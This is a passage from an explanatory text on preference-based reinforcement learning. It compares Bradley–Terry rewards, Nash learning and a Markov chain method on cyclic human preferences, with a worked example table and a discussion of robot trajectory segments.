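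Engineers can find the mix by training one agent instead of two competing ones. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several trajectories from one agent, compare every pair, and reward each trajectory with the share of its comparisons that it wins. The reward is still a single number, but it depends on which other trajectories were sampled. They prove that the average of the agent's policies over the course of training approaches the Nash mix. The latest policy may keep circling, much as the agent did in the last section when the engineer kept refitting its reward. Munos and colleagues avoid this by comparing the current policy with a blend of itself and the starting policy, which makes the latest policy converge too.

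If raters compare C with A only a tenth as often as the other pairs, a reward fitted with Bradley–Terry predicts the wrong winner for that pair. A pairwise model, which predicts each pair separately, still predicts the correct winner given enough answers.

The evidence that Nash learning works better in practice is limited. Munos and colleagues tested it on summarising text, and an AI judge preferred the best version's summaries to those of a standard reward-trained model 59.8% of the time. They say the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior.

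### A chain of replacements

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that Nash learning prepares for the worst possible rival, which may be too pessimistic for training a generative model. In their alternative, the system starts with one output and repeatedly replaces it with another, favouring outputs that people prefer to the current one. The probability of moving from $x$ to $y$ is proportional to

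$$e^{U(x,y)} \times (\text{how often the original model produces } y),$$

where $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. The share of time it spends on each output in the long run becomes the new policy.

Suppose $U$ is the log-odds and the original model produces A, B and C equally often. In the balanced cycle, the chain moves from A to C 57% of the time, stays at A 29% of the time and moves to B 14% of the time. It therefore tends to go round the cycle, and in the long run it spends a third of its time on each clip, which matches the result of Nash learning.

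The methods differ when the cycle is uneven. The next table uses the earlier example, in which raters choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. In the last three rows, the policy stays close to an equal mix of A, B and C, as engineers usually keep a language model close to its starting point.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley–Terry score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
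| Nash mix | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Bradley–Terry, kept close to an equal mix | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| Nash learning, kept close to an equal mix | 44% | 16% | 40% |
| Markov chain | 42% | 21% | 37% |

The pure Nash mix favours C, although A has the most wins overall. A's large majority over B helps little against a rival that plays C. The last three rows are much closer together, so staying near the starting point can matter more than the choice between a scalar and a cyclic model.

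Koriyama and Liang prove that the Markov chain and Nash learning agree closely when the part of $U$ that a scalar can't represent is small. If that part is zero, both give exactly the policy that a scalar reward would. They also find that the first step of the chain approximately matches training on a scalar reward, and that the second step includes most of the correction for cycles.

### Trajectory segments

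None of these papers tests its method on trajectory segments labelled by people. The General Preference Model, the hybrid and Nash learning were tested on text. Swamy and colleagues come closest because they used simulated robots, but a program generated the preferences from known rewards. For the cyclic tests, it combined the preferences of several simulated groups. Their method consistently found the Nash mix, whereas an agent trained with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. Because their method compares whole trajectories, it also handled preferences that aren't a sum over steps, such as one for high reward early on but limited reward in the last quarter.

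*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same goal for trajectories in general, to find a policy whose trajectories people prefer to those of any other policy. Recent work on trajectory segments still mostly uses a scalar reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) says researchers commonly use Bradley–Terry with the summed reward of each segment.

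Switching would also make robots harder to train. A summed reward gives the agent a number for every step, while a trajectory's share of wins measures only how the whole attempt compared with others, so the agent has to work out which steps helped. The wins also have to come from comparisons with the agent's current behaviour, so a preference model trained on early, clumsy hops would have to compare skilled ones that no rater has seen.
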